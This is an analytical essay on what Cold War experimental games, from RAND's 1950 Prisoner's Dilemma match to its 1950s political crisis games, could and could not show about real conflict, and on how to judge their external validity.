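# What Cold War experimental gaming learned about its own external validity

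## What an experimental game is and what its external validity means

An experimental game is a situation with rules that a researcher sets up to study how people choose when their choices jointly decide the outcome. From 1950, researchers at the RAND Corporation (a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the US Air Force), at universities and in the Pentagon had people play out simplified conflicts in such games. The games ranged from choosing between two buttons for pennies to spending days acting as the Soviet government. The researchers hoped to learn how people and states behave in conflicts that nobody can stage for study, such as an arms race or a nuclear crisis.

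External validity is whether a result holds for people, settings and times other than those of the experiment. For an experimental game, the question is when play in a simplified conflict can tell us about a real one. A player who betrays a partner over three cents has really betrayed them, but it is far from obvious what the same player would do with more at stake, let alone what a foreign ministry would do. Researchers face the question again in the 2020s, now that they use AI systems as players.

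### The payoff matrix and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest kind of experimental game is the matrix game. A single table, the payoff matrix, describes it completely by listing what each player receives for every combination of choices. The most studied matrix game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which two RAND researchers introduced in an experiment in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing each other's choice. Here is a version in points.

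| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | Row 3, Column 3 | Row 0, Column 5 |
| **Row defects** | Row 5, Column 0 | Row 1, Column 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, which game theorists describe by saying that defection dominates cooperation. Column's position is the same, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium (after the mathematician John Nash), a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

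When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Yet if both know which round is the last, the equilibrium prediction is still that they defect in every round. The argument, called backward induction, starts from the last round. Suppose there are 100 rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both players defect in it, as they would in a single play, whatever has happened before. In round 99 they can foresee this, and nothing they do now will change it. Cooperating in round 99 therefore earns no reward, and both defect. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round. The players finish with 100 points each, while two players who cooperated throughout would have 300 each. The argument works for any known number of rounds, but it depends on a strong assumption, that each player expects the other to reason this way, expects the other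 to expect it, and so on.

In a comment on the 1950 experiment, reproduced in Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), Nash judged that a hundred trials were too many for anyone to reason the chain through. He pointed instead to a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting in every round after that. With the points above, two players who follow this strategy earn 300 each over 100 rounds, and the most either could gain by departing from it is 2 points, by defecting in the last round.

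If the players don't know when the game will stop, the strategy can be an exact equilibrium. If *w* is the chance that another round follows, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *w*) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 point in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *w* is one half or more. The theory therefore rules cooperation out if the players know which round is last, but can allow it indefinitely if they don't. Anyone who uses the game to model two rival states has to say which version applies, and rivals rarely know when their last encounter will be.

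### Four kinds of game

Cold War researchers used four kinds of game, and the main difference between them lies in how the consequences of a move come about.

In a matrix game, the payoff table fixes the players' choices and the payoffs for each combination of choices. A session may take an hour, so a researcher can run many pairs of players and change one thing at a time.

In a free-play political game, teams act as governments and may propose any move a government could plausibly make. Referees then decide what happens as a result, which is called adjudication. One play can last for days, and no two plays are alike.

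In some simulations, people lead invented nations and decide on budgets, arms and alliances, while formulas determine part of the result, such as how fast an economy grows.

In a computer tournament, programs take the place of live players in a repeated matrix game. Each entrant submits a program with a strategy for the game, and a computer plays the programs against one another and adds up the points.

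### Internal, external and ecological validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in a 1957 paper, *Factors Relevant to the Validity of Experiments in Social Settings*. *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences* (Jiménez-Buedo and Russo, 2021) quotes his question for each. For internal validity, the question is whether the experimental stimulus did in fact "make some significant difference in this specific instance". For external validity, it is "to what populations, settings, and variables can this effect be generalized?"

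Suppose a researcher lets some pairs talk before a Prisoner's Dilemma, and these pairs cooperate more than pairs who stayed silent. If a coin toss decided who could talk, talking probably caused the difference. If the pairs chose for themselves, the friendlier ones may have chosen to talk, and they may have cooperated more because they were friendlier. That is a problem of internal validity. Whether a hotline between two capitals would have a similar effect is a question of external validity, which assigning the pairs by coin toss does not answer.

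Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. They thought the question of external validity was "never completely answerable", for the same reason that past cases can't prove what will happen in the next one. Campbell's later co-authored work added that validity belongs to inferences, and only loosely speaking to experiments. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo take this seriously. The same experiment can support one conclusion but not another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the Prisoner's Dilemma "is externally valid" without specifying the conclusion to be drawn from it.

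They also complain that focusing on internal and external validity draws attention away from construct validity, which concerns whether a study's procedures and measures represent the concepts the researcher names. The payoff table above illustrates the problem. A player may defect to exploit the other player, hoping to get 5 instead of 3, or to protect himself, fearing he will get 0 instead of 1. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, so a researcher who labels it "competitiveness" has gone beyond the data even without generalizing outside the experiment.

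In its popular sense, ecological validity means that an experimental situation resembles the natural one it stands for. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) recount in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it indicates. They find the popular meaning too vague to be useful and want researchers to name the particular context they care about. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both uses. Whichever meaning one uses, the advice of Holleman and colleagues seems right for games, since a game can be realistic in some respects and not in others. A crisis game may reproduce the telephones, the maps and the lack of sleep but not the fear of being killed.

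The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner gave a stricter definition in 1977, also reported by Holleman and colleagues, which requires that subjects experience the situation as having the properties the investigator assumes it has. Games may not meet this requirement. *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection With Games* (Gundry and Deterding, 2019) lists the frame of play itself among the threats, because people who know they are playing may look for ways to win that they would not look for in the same activity outside a game.

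A free-play game is certainly more like diplomacy than a payoff table is, but that alone does not make its results more likely to hold in diplomacy. Campbell and Stanley said that internal and external validity are often at odds, which can suggest that a researcher gains external validity simply by giving up control. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, point out that this is hard to reconcile with another common claim among methodologists, that internal validity is a precondition of external validity. If nobody knows what caused a result inside the game, giving up still more control can hardly make it a better guide to the world. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller also doubt that "artificiality" is a clear enough concept to support the idea of a trade-off.

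### Demand characteristics

People who take part in an experiment know they are in one, and they usually want it to go well. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) gave the name "demand characteristics" to the cues that convey to subjects what the experimenter hopes to find. These cues include campus rumour, the wording of the invitation, the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, subjects who take a test before and after a treatment can work out that the experimenter expects a change.

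Orne discovered how strong this motive was by accident, while looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Subjects received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and were told only that the experimenter would return eventually. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They kept going for hours, and later explained that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar. Acquaintances whom Orne asked to do five push-ups as a favour asked why, while people asked to do them as part of an experiment asked where. Orne acknowledged that these were informal trials with three or four subjects in a group. They are stronger evidence that subjects comply than that they guess what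 the experimenter expects. As evidence of guessing, Orne cited his own earlier study, in which an effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

The bias can run in either direction. Orne suspected that cues influence subjects most when they are not obvious, and that subjects who see plainly what the experimenter wants may go out of their way to avoid doing it. A researcher cannot simply remove the cues, because subjects will form some idea of the purpose from whatever they have. The researcher can try to find out what subjects believed, but Orne warned that both researcher and subject have reason to keep quiet, because a subject who admits to having seen through the experiment spoils the data.

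Players in a game may be responding to the simulated conflict or to the exercise itself. An officer in a crisis game may hold back from nuclear war because it looks unwise, or because everyone in the room understands that it would end the game early, and the transcript may be the same in both cases.

### Four claims a game can support

Validity depends on the inference, so this section separates four inferences that people have drawn from games. Each is a stronger claim than the one before.

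The weakest claim is that something could happen. A team in a political game might close a sea lane that planners had assumed would stay open. One play is enough to suggest the possibility, if someone who knows the real situation confirms that the real actor has the means and could have a motive. It doesn't show how likely the closure is. If the lane closes in three games out of four, the reason may be the briefing papers or one forceful player.

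A stronger claim is that a theory passes or fails under the conditions it assumes. Game theorists derive what players will do if they want the payoffs in the table and understand the rules. A laboratory can supply those conditions, and then it does not matter that it looks nothing like a summit meeting. The evidence has to show that the conditions held, including that the players cared about the payoffs. The economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that answers about imaginary choices are worthless, because subjects cannot know how they would react. Roth traces this concern forward to economists' present practice of paying subjects according to their choices. The evidence also has to show that the subjects played the game the theory describes. Nash insisted that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, which makes them a poor test of a prediction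 about single plays.

Another question is how far a prediction can miss before the theory counts as having failed. Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the responder gets a penny at most. In experiments, the most common proposal is an even split, and a proposer who asks for two thirds or more has a good chance of being refused. Researchers varied the stakes, the country, the players' anonymity and their experience, but no combination produced the predicted result reliably enough for a defender of the theory to dismiss the other results as peculiar to their laboratories.

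A still stronger claim is that a game shows the direction, though not the size, of an effect that holds elsewhere, for example that talking raises cooperation. Samuelson recommends attending to direction because a theory may identify a real influence and still get the exact numbers wrong. Even predictions of direction can fail in the laboratory. In some bargaining experiments players responded to outside options as the theory implies, but in another they did not respond consistently to the cost of delay. To support a claim about direction, researchers need to find an internally valid difference, then find the same difference among other people and in other settings, including some outside any game. They also need to explain why the effect should carry over.

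EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* advises repeating a study in both very similar and very different conditions. Repeating it in similar conditions matters because the original result may not recur even then. The guide cites a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments, in which only 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the 95% confidence interval of the repetition.

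The strongest claim is a forecast of what particular actors will do. Naar (2020), in *Gaming Anthropology*, divides external validity into generalizability, whether the same game gives the same result with other people or in other contexts, and parallelism, whether people's conduct in the game matches their conduct outside it. A result might recur in every country without matching how the players behave outside the game. A forecast needs parallelism for the particular actors it concerns. The evidence would be predictions written down before the event, over enough cases for the misses to count, that were more accurate than the same forecasters' predictions without a game. One striking success is weak evidence, because a game with many plays produces many outcomes and people remember the one that came true. Cold War gamers could not recruit the Soviet leadership, so Americans played it, and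 any forecast had to hold despite differences in person, country and stakes.

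## RAND's first matrix games, 1950 to 1960

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had two men play a matrix game 100 times for pennies. They wanted to see whether people choose Nash equilibrium strategies. Roth recounts that they expected the game to be a demanding test, because its equilibrium pays both players much less than cooperation would.

The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John Williams, a mathematician at RAND. Their game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, but according to Econlib (2013), the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it that name only later. Alchian and Williams therefore had no story about prisoners to guide them, only this table of payoffs in pennies.

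| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian ½, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams ½ |

Defection dominates for both men, but the payoffs favour Williams, who gets half a cent more than Alchian whenever they make the same move. If both defected in all 100 rounds, Alchian would finish with nothing and Williams with 50 cents. If both cooperated throughout, Alchian would finish with 50 cents and Williams with a dollar.

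### What Alchian and Williams did

Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Roth reports that Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Only one set of outcomes fits all four numbers, with both men cooperating in 60 rounds, both defecting in 14, Alchian alone defecting in 18, and Williams alone defecting in 8.

The equilibrium prediction was mutual defection in every round, but both men defected in only 14 of the 100 rounds. Their earnings look a little less damaging to the prediction. Together they earned 105 cents, about halfway between the 50 cents they would have earned by always defecting and the 150 cents they would have earned by always cooperating.

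Williams saw the value of cooperating early and began doing it, while Alchian started out expecting both of them to defect. After about ten rounds, both were cooperating most of the time. But Alchian still defected occasionally, unhappy that Williams was earning more, and Williams would defect in the next round to punish him. Both men wrote comments as they played. Williams called Alchian "a shady character" and complained, "He can't stand success." *Fairness vs Goodness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes more from both logs, including Williams's "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way" and Alchian's "He won't share."

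Alchian was trying to end the game with the same winnings as Williams. If he had defected alone once after every four rounds of mutual cooperation, and Williams had tolerated it, each man would have made 3 cents every five rounds, or 60 cents over the whole game. Compared with constant cooperation, that would have cost Williams 40 cents to give Alchian an extra 10, so Williams understandably resisted. Their logs show that Williams saw these defections as betrayals, while Alchian saw them as a way to claim a fair share. Without the logs, Flood and Dresher would have had only a list of defections, and they could easily have attributed Alchian's to greed.

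Both men knew which round would be the last, and they worried about it in their comments. They cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not tend to choose equilibrium strategies. John Nash disagreed, and they printed his comment with their report.

Nash thought Flood and Dresher had observed one play of a very large game rather than 100 separate games. In a zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, a researcher can treat a series of rounds as separate games. Here the rounds affected one another, as Williams's punishments show, so each man was really choosing a plan for all 100 rounds, including how he would react to whatever the other did. On this view, the experiment could not test the prediction that two people who meet once will defect.

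He then conceded that theory, strictly applied, still predicts defection in every round of the large game, by backward induction. But his strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, and then defecting for good, comes very close to an equilibrium. With these payoffs, Alchian could gain at most half a cent by departing from it, and Williams one cent, in each case by defecting in the last round. If the game had no fixed end, the strategy would be an exact equilibrium as long as the chance of another round was always at least two in three.

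Nash thought one should expect something close to this strategy, perhaps with a few tests of the other player's nerve along the way and "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". He was surprised by how much money the two men had failed to collect, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

He also proposed a better experiment, in which the researchers would rotate the opponents and tell nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. A player could then neither reward nor punish anyone, so each round would be independent of the others.

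Flood and Dresher welcomed Nash's comment but kept their interpretation. Nash was right that they had not tested the single-play prediction, but equilibrium theory also makes a definite prediction for a series with a known end, and Alchian and Williams did not come close to it. Nash's explanation, that the chain of reasoning is too long for anyone to follow, is plausible, but it amounts to admitting that the exact equilibrium does not describe what people do. The near-equilibrium he proposed instead doesn't fit very well either, since neither man defected for good after the other defected. They punished each other and then went back to cooperating. Nash described the flurry at the end after he had seen the results, so his description does not count as a successful prediction.

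Econlib also repeats a story that the result upset Nash so much that he stopped working on game theory. The story is hearsay, and two years later Nash was running game experiments of his own.

One pair of players is weak evidence for either reading, though Roth notes that many later experiments also found play far from equilibrium and well short of full cooperation.

### Flood's bargains and learning experiments

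Flood published the match in 1958 as one of six experiments and analyses in *Some Experimental Games*. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had set out a theory of non-zero-sum games in 1944, and Flood wanted to know whether it applied to people who were really bargaining.

One of Flood's examples is the sale of a used car. A dealer would pay the owner $300 and charge a buyer $400 for a similar car. Any price in between leaves the owner and buyer both better off than trading with the dealer, but the usual theory does not predict which price they will settle on. Flood proposed that they split the difference, at $350 here, and judged that this principle worked satisfactorily in his experiments.

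He and Dresher thought that a principle of this kind also made better sense of the 100-round game than equilibrium did, but the results support them only modestly. Constant defection would have paid Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Cooperation could add a dollar to that total, and splitting the dollar equally would give Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar, exactly what constant cooperation pays. Alchian came within 10 cents of his figure, but Williams fell 35 cents short. Alchian also thought this division unfair, because he wanted equal totals and the principle gives equal gains. The payoff table doesn't determine whether people will regard equal totals or equal gains as splitting the difference.

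Flood also suggested that people who play the same game repeatedly tend to start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one, and that they bargain badly when it is hard to work out what an outcome is worth to them. The second point matters for any test of the theory, because the theory assumes that players know their payoffs. He also computed a fair way to divide five parcels of objects among five people who valued them differently, and considered what would happen if some of the five formed a coalition.

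Flood also tried to describe how players learn. *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* applied Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller's model of rat behaviour to people who could improve their strategy over a series of plays. *Testing Organization Theories* (Flood, 1952) extended this approach to two people making decisions together. It proposed an experiment in which neither subject would know who the other was or what the other was paid. They would communicate only by proposing an option and by accepting, rejecting or passing on the other's proposal. Rejecting a proposal would cost a fraction of a cent, to imitate the hurt a group member feels when turning down someone else's idea.

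Flood tried a crude version with himself as one of the two subjects and found it "surprisingly realistic", meaning that he had real trouble making up his mind and felt the two of them ought to be able to talk and cooperate. His reactions to his own game are poor evidence of how anyone else would experience it, and he offered them only as a reason to continue. For a stricter test, he planned to estimate a few numbers for each person, such as how fast that person's preferences changed after a reward, and then check the estimates for "predictive validity in rather different situations". Ideally, a person's numbers would stay the same with a new partner. Flood was asking about external validity five years before Campbell named it, although his first check would only have compared one laboratory game with another. He expected that for some time the experiments would serve mainly to improve the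 model and the methods of testing it.

Another of Flood's pilot studies examined subjects' beliefs about the task. Psychologists had found that people who guess which of two lights will flash next end up guessing each light about as often as it flashes. This is a mistake if the order is random. If one light flashes 70% of the time, always picking it is right 70% of the time, while matching the frequencies is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But the experimenters had not told their subjects that the order was random, and a person who suspects a pattern has good reason to keep trying different guesses. Flood tested whether people's strategy depends on whether they believe the order is random or has a pattern. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, reviewing the volume that contained the study (Suppes 1955, *Decision Processes*), reported that the results did not settle the matter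 but justified more work. He also pointed out that subjects in the original experiments had no money at stake, and asked whether they would have guessed the same way if they had.

### Coalition games

In the summer of 1952, the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan held a conference in Santa Monica on decision-making experiments. They chose the location so that people from RAND could attend. Nash and three other mathematicians, G. Kalisch, John Milnor and E. D. Nering, reported there on games with more than two players and published the work in 1954.

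In games with three or more players, the main question is which players will join together and how they will divide their winnings. If any two of three players can claim 60 cents by joining together, and all three together can claim no more, the Shapley value gives each player 20 cents, the average of what he adds to the group over all the orders in which it could form. In one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's solutions, two players take 30 cents each and the third gets nothing. Kalisch and his colleagues compared such theories with what people did. They also tested strategic equivalence, the claim that people should play two games alike if the games differ only in their unit of payment and in fixed sums that each player gets regardless of the outcome.

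The players took home money in proportion to their payoffs. In some games, players did not know who their opponents were and could do little except bid, accept, decline or make a counter-bid. The researchers explained that nobody yet had a theory of unrestricted negotiation, so they limited negotiation to what a theory could cover. This made the games a fairer test of the theory, but it also removed much of what happens when people bargain face to face.

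The theories that Kalisch and his colleagues tested in their 1954 study left out personality traits such as talkativeness. *Personality and Cognitive Differences Affecting Three Person Negotiations* (2015), a student thesis that builds on the study, reports that talkative players were more likely to get into a coalition. Players were also more cooperative than the theories implied, and Kalisch and his colleagues suspected that the players were afraid of being left out. That fear would be sensible in the 60-cent game, where a player who held out for a better offer could end up with nothing.

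Another experiment in the same volume suggests that players also care about who is ahead. Paul Hoffman, Leon Festinger and Douglas Lawrence gave one player an advantage at the start. Suppes reports that the others then tended to shut that player out of coalitions, even at a loss to themselves. They did so more when the game seemed important and when they saw the player as their equal.

Support for the theories was mixed, and Suppes called the results "somewhat tentative", but they seem to have discouraged the researchers. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Sylvia Nasar's view, from her biography of Nash, *A Beautiful Mind*, that the results undermined the researchers' remaining confidence in game theory as a way of predicting behaviour. Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction. A few small games, some of which partly supported the theories, were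 weak evidence for such broad conclusions.

Kalisch and his colleagues advised later experimenters not to keep the same players together, because they will treat a run of plays as a single, more complicated game. Nash had raised the same objection to Flood and Dresher's experiment. They also recommended games in which the players' positions are unequal. In symmetric games players had often agreed to divide the money equally, and the researchers hoped that an unequal game would have no obviously fair division. Roth takes this to mean that a sense of fairness can outweigh the money, so that people play a different game from the one the experimenter designed. Unequal positions may help, but the match between Alchian and Williams shows that they don't always solve the problem, since those two players fought about the inequality itself.

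### Lave on why laboratories disagreed

By the end of the 1950s, researchers had run many more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, with conflicting results. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote the standard game theory textbook of the time, had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the game repeatedly. Some experimenters found little cooperation and declared the conjecture unsupported. In the RAND paper *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) reported much higher levels of cooperation, described the techniques that produced them, and asked why the two sets of findings differed.

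Lave's answer was that economists and psychologists had set up nominally the same game in different ways because they were interested in different questions. This explanation is persuasive, but comparing experiments that differ in several respects cannot show which difference mattered. That requires varying one feature at a time, as psychologists did with instructions and stakes over the following years.

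If Lave was right, a payoff table does not define the situation subjects are in. Two laboratories can use the same table while their subjects differ in whether they expect to meet again, whether they want the most money or an even score, and what they think the task is about. An experiment can fail to create the situation its theory describes, so its result does not test that theory, whatever it might suggest about the outside world. Correcting this can also make the experiment less like the conflicts that interested RAND. Rotating opponents, as Nash proposed, would have given Flood and Dresher a cleaner test of single plays, but the United States and the Soviet Union faced each other repeatedly.

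## RAND's two political games, 1954 to 1956

A payoff table leaves out most of what goes on between rival states, including their alliances, economies and domestic politics. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game that included some of these factors, and both games were called the Cold War Game. The mathematicians built theirs first, but the social scientists thought it absurd and built their own to replace it. Players started a nuclear war more than once in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructed both games from RAND's archives and argues that the second game's realism made its players more restrained.

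The two divisions were repeating an old disagreement among soldiers. As Bessner (2013) recounts in *The Night Watchman*, the Prussian army adopted a war game with an elaborate rulebook in the 1820s, and in the 1870s two Prussian generals wanted to abolish the rules and let a referee direct the play. Robert Specht, a mathematician at RAND, saw the difficulty with both approaches: a realistic game soon gives its players too much to handle and can't be repeated exactly, while a game that is easy to repeat has probably left out something important.

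### The mathematicians' game

Alexander Mood, Olaf Helmer and J. O'Connell, who designed the first game, hoped to develop it into a way of testing real strategies. Mood argued in 1954 that war gaming could now solve problems previously left to expert judgment. Helmer saw war gaming as a substitute for experiments that nobody could perform, such as dropping bombs on armies and factories.

Helmer argued that a game could predict what a strategy would lead to if one player followed that strategy, for example an American one, and the other players reacted as nearly as possible as the other countries would. He compared each player to an "analogue computer", a machine that imitates one physical process with another. The player stands in for a black box that receives information about the situation and produces decisions. Political experts could help build the model and supply data for it, but Helmer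 did not want them to exercise intuitive judgment once play began.

This is a claim to forecast, and it depends on players reacting as real governments do, which nothing in the game could establish. Helmer admitted in May 1954 that political science was not very good at prediction. If nobody can predict how the Soviet government would react to an American move, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a player was imitating it correctly.

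The designers first considered giving each player a country. They decided instead that each player would represent a centre of power, which allowed the players to manage nineteen countries jointly. Each country had an economy with five commodities. Players traded, negotiated alliances and tried to gain control of countries, and they could use underground organisations to sabotage an army, call strikes or overthrow a government. They could also acquire foreign bases and fight conventional or atomic wars. A game took two weeks.

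Players could see one another's boards. The staff of RAND's systems research laboratory, where the games took place, complained that this turned the exercise into "just a game" and stopped the referees from controlling what each player knew. The staff had already objected to representing countries with chips on a board because they feared players would concentrate on handling chips and neglect long-range strategy.

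A set of rules from 1955 fixed the effects of a hydrogen-bomb attack in advance.

| Circumstances of the attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has hit the attacker earlier that year, or the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The rules also listed higher losses of 60%, 40% and 30% that applied in all circumstances. A quarter of the target's effective population had to go into emergency service the following year. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the largest loss counted.

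The two lines in the table give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital and have not been attacked before. If the first country attacks, the second falls to 50. The second can retaliate, but because it has already been hit, it destroys only 30 units, leaving the first with 70. Both would have kept 100 in peace, so neither has a reason to want a war, but a player who expects one does better to start it.

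Committee minutes from May 1954 describe a play in which the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs among their earliest moves. The third player, "a synthetic Middle East", then occupied them both. The final round began in the present, covered about two years and ended when atomic war broke out. The two plays used different versions of the game, so the 1955 rules may not have applied to both. RAND recorded the whole two-week game, but Emery found that RAND no longer had a machine that could play the 1954 recordings, so the players' reasons for using nuclear weapons are unknown.

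### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, a German exile who headed RAND's Social Science Division, led the work on the second game with his colleague Herbert Goldhamer. Both had seen foreign policy made firsthand, Speier in several wartime agencies and Goldhamer at the Korean War armistice talks. Speier thought game theory was useful, but considered its insights "nonsense" when analysts used them without the history and politics behind a decision.

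RAND built a free-play political game in which teams of regional specialists acted as the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. A team submitted each move to the referees dated and in writing, usually with its reasons and the results it expected. The referees checked that the move was within the government's legal and political power, and the team could dispute their judgment. The team also proposed who should know about the move, but the referees could overrule the proposal, and might leak part of the move or pass on false information about it. The other teams then responded in turn.

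A separate team, called "Nature", introduced events that no government controls, such as a famine, a riot, a new technology or the death of a leader. Goldhamer thought that without Nature the game would reduce world politics to government decisions.

The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would. The American team could follow whatever strategy it judged best, even one that the current administration or American voters would never accept. This let the designers try out a wide range of American strategies, but the game as a whole could not forecast what would happen, because one of the two main governments was not behaving as it would in reality.

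The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each and served mainly to work out the design. A dozen RAND staff members spent about half their time on the third round for four weeks in the summer of 1955. Thirteen people, including three senior foreign service officers from the State Department, worked almost full time on the fourth for a month. Real news kept disrupting the early rounds, so the designers set later ones slightly in the future.

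In the fourth round, the Soviet team modernised its forces while pursuing an outwardly peaceful foreign policy, which caused more trouble for the Western alliance than threats might have. The European teams did not want to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics made sense, and they became increasingly aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The French kept changing their government and their commitments, which frustrated the Americans. The allies' discussions produced an analysis of when the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe. In its own assessment, the division judged this analysis one of the most useful results of the game.

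None of the four rounds ended in nuclear war. W. P. Davison, a RAND researcher who summarised the work on political gaming in 1958, reported that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print, and criticised Western leaders for timidity, were usually just as cautious when they had to make the decisions. Davison added that players judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

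This observation compares the same people inside and outside the game, and it suggests that what experts write about a crisis is a poor guide to what they would do in charge of one. But it is a colleague's impression of how players usually behaved. A proper test would have compared each player's published recommendations with that player's moves. It would also have needed to rule out the possibility that people take fewer risks when colleagues and visiting diplomats are about to criticise every move. Finding out whether the game or the article better predicts conduct in office would require following the players who later held office.

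### Why only one game went nuclear

According to Emery, the realism of the second game made its players feel the weight of their decisions. It engaged their empathy for the people a nuclear war would kill, and so their moral judgment. This restrained them, even though nobody in either game seems to have made an explicitly moral argument. In the first game, the dead were a percentage in a table, and the players felt no such restraint. Emery argues that self-interest and deterrence cannot explain the difference, because they should have restrained the players of both games.

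That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Self-interest would restrain both sets of players equally only if nuclear war were equally bad for them in both games. Under the 1955 rules, a player who struck first could expect to keep 70% of his capital after retaliation and still have a functioning country. In the free-play game, referees decided the consequences of an attack, with no table limiting the damage to 30%. A player who cared only about his own side's outcome might therefore start a war under the 1955 rules but not in free play.

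Emery calls the comparison a strong test because the two games took place in the same organisation at about the same time, but the games had little else in common.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| **Players** | Only one political scientist among them | Regional specialists, with State Department officers in the fourth round |
| **Role** | Centres of power that jointly ran nineteen countries | Governments |
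| **Moves** | Those the rules provided for | Anything the referees accepted as feasible |
| **Information** | Boards open to all players | Secret moves, which referees could leak |
| **Effect of a hydrogen bomb** | Fixed percentages | Referees' judgment |
| **Length** | Two weeks | From a few days to four weeks |
| **Nuclear war** | In at least two plays | In none of four rounds |

The roles alone might account for the result. Helmer described the first game as a constant struggle for power, by means that included bribery, subversion and war. Someone who is trying to gain control of countries has an obvious use for a weapon that destroys half of a rival's capital. In the second game, the Soviet team's task was to do what the Soviet government would do, and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A team that opened with hydrogen bombs would simply have been playing its part badly.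 (In 2026, researchers who had AI language models play crisis games found that the stated objective changed the models' use of nuclear weapons.)

The referees may also account for some of the restraint, since a team that wanted to launch a surprise attack would have had to put it in writing and perhaps defend it to a referee who could amend it. The teams may have had little temptation to attack anyway. The Soviet team avoided aggressive moves in the fourth round, so the Americans had little reason to consider a nuclear strike, and their not launching one is weak evidence of how they would have behaved in a crisis.

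The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. A player who can see an opponent's board may notice preparations for an attack and strike first, which the 1955 rules would reward. But open boards also remove the fear of a hidden attack, and that fear can itself start a war. The pace of play matters too, because a game that covers more time has more opportunities for war. The final round of the mathematicians' game covered about two years, while Goldhamer deliberately kept the second game slow so that players could discuss each move.

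There were also very few rounds. If each free-play round had a 30% chance of ending in nuclear war, four independent rounds would all avoid it 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Even if the chance were 50%, all four would avoid it one time in sixteen. The real evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because the first two rounds were short design sessions and several people played in more than one round.

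In a controlled comparison, the researchers would have randomly assigned players from a single pool to the different versions. They would have given every group the same opening situation, objectives and span of simulated time, and changed one feature at a time. To test Emery's explanation, they could have reported the same losses from a hydrogen bomb to half the groups as percentages and to the other half as news from named cities. They would also have needed to measure players' emotions before the decision, since destroying Moscow in the game may change how a player feels about it.

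This would have taken a lot of work. Even if realism reduced the rate of nuclear war from 80% to 20%, researchers would need about a dozen games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A dozen rounds on the scale of the fourth would have occupied thirteen people for a year. RAND did return to the question on a smaller scale. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964), Averch and Lavin drew on three later games to discuss how a game's structure affects decisions and how escalation in games differs from escalation in real crises.

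Even a clean result would have shown only that realism makes players more restrained, not that restrained players are a better guide to what governments do. The four peaceful rounds agree with history, in that the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight a nuclear war in 1955 or 1956, but so does a forecast that nothing unusual will happen, which takes much less work to produce.

I think Emery's explanation could well be partly right, and Davison's report of exhausted, anxious players gives it some support. Emery also acknowledges that nobody knows for certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons, and mentions that they may not have taken the game seriously or may have been testing its limits. The third player's occupation of two devastated superpowers seems to fit with people enjoying themselves.

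### What each side claimed

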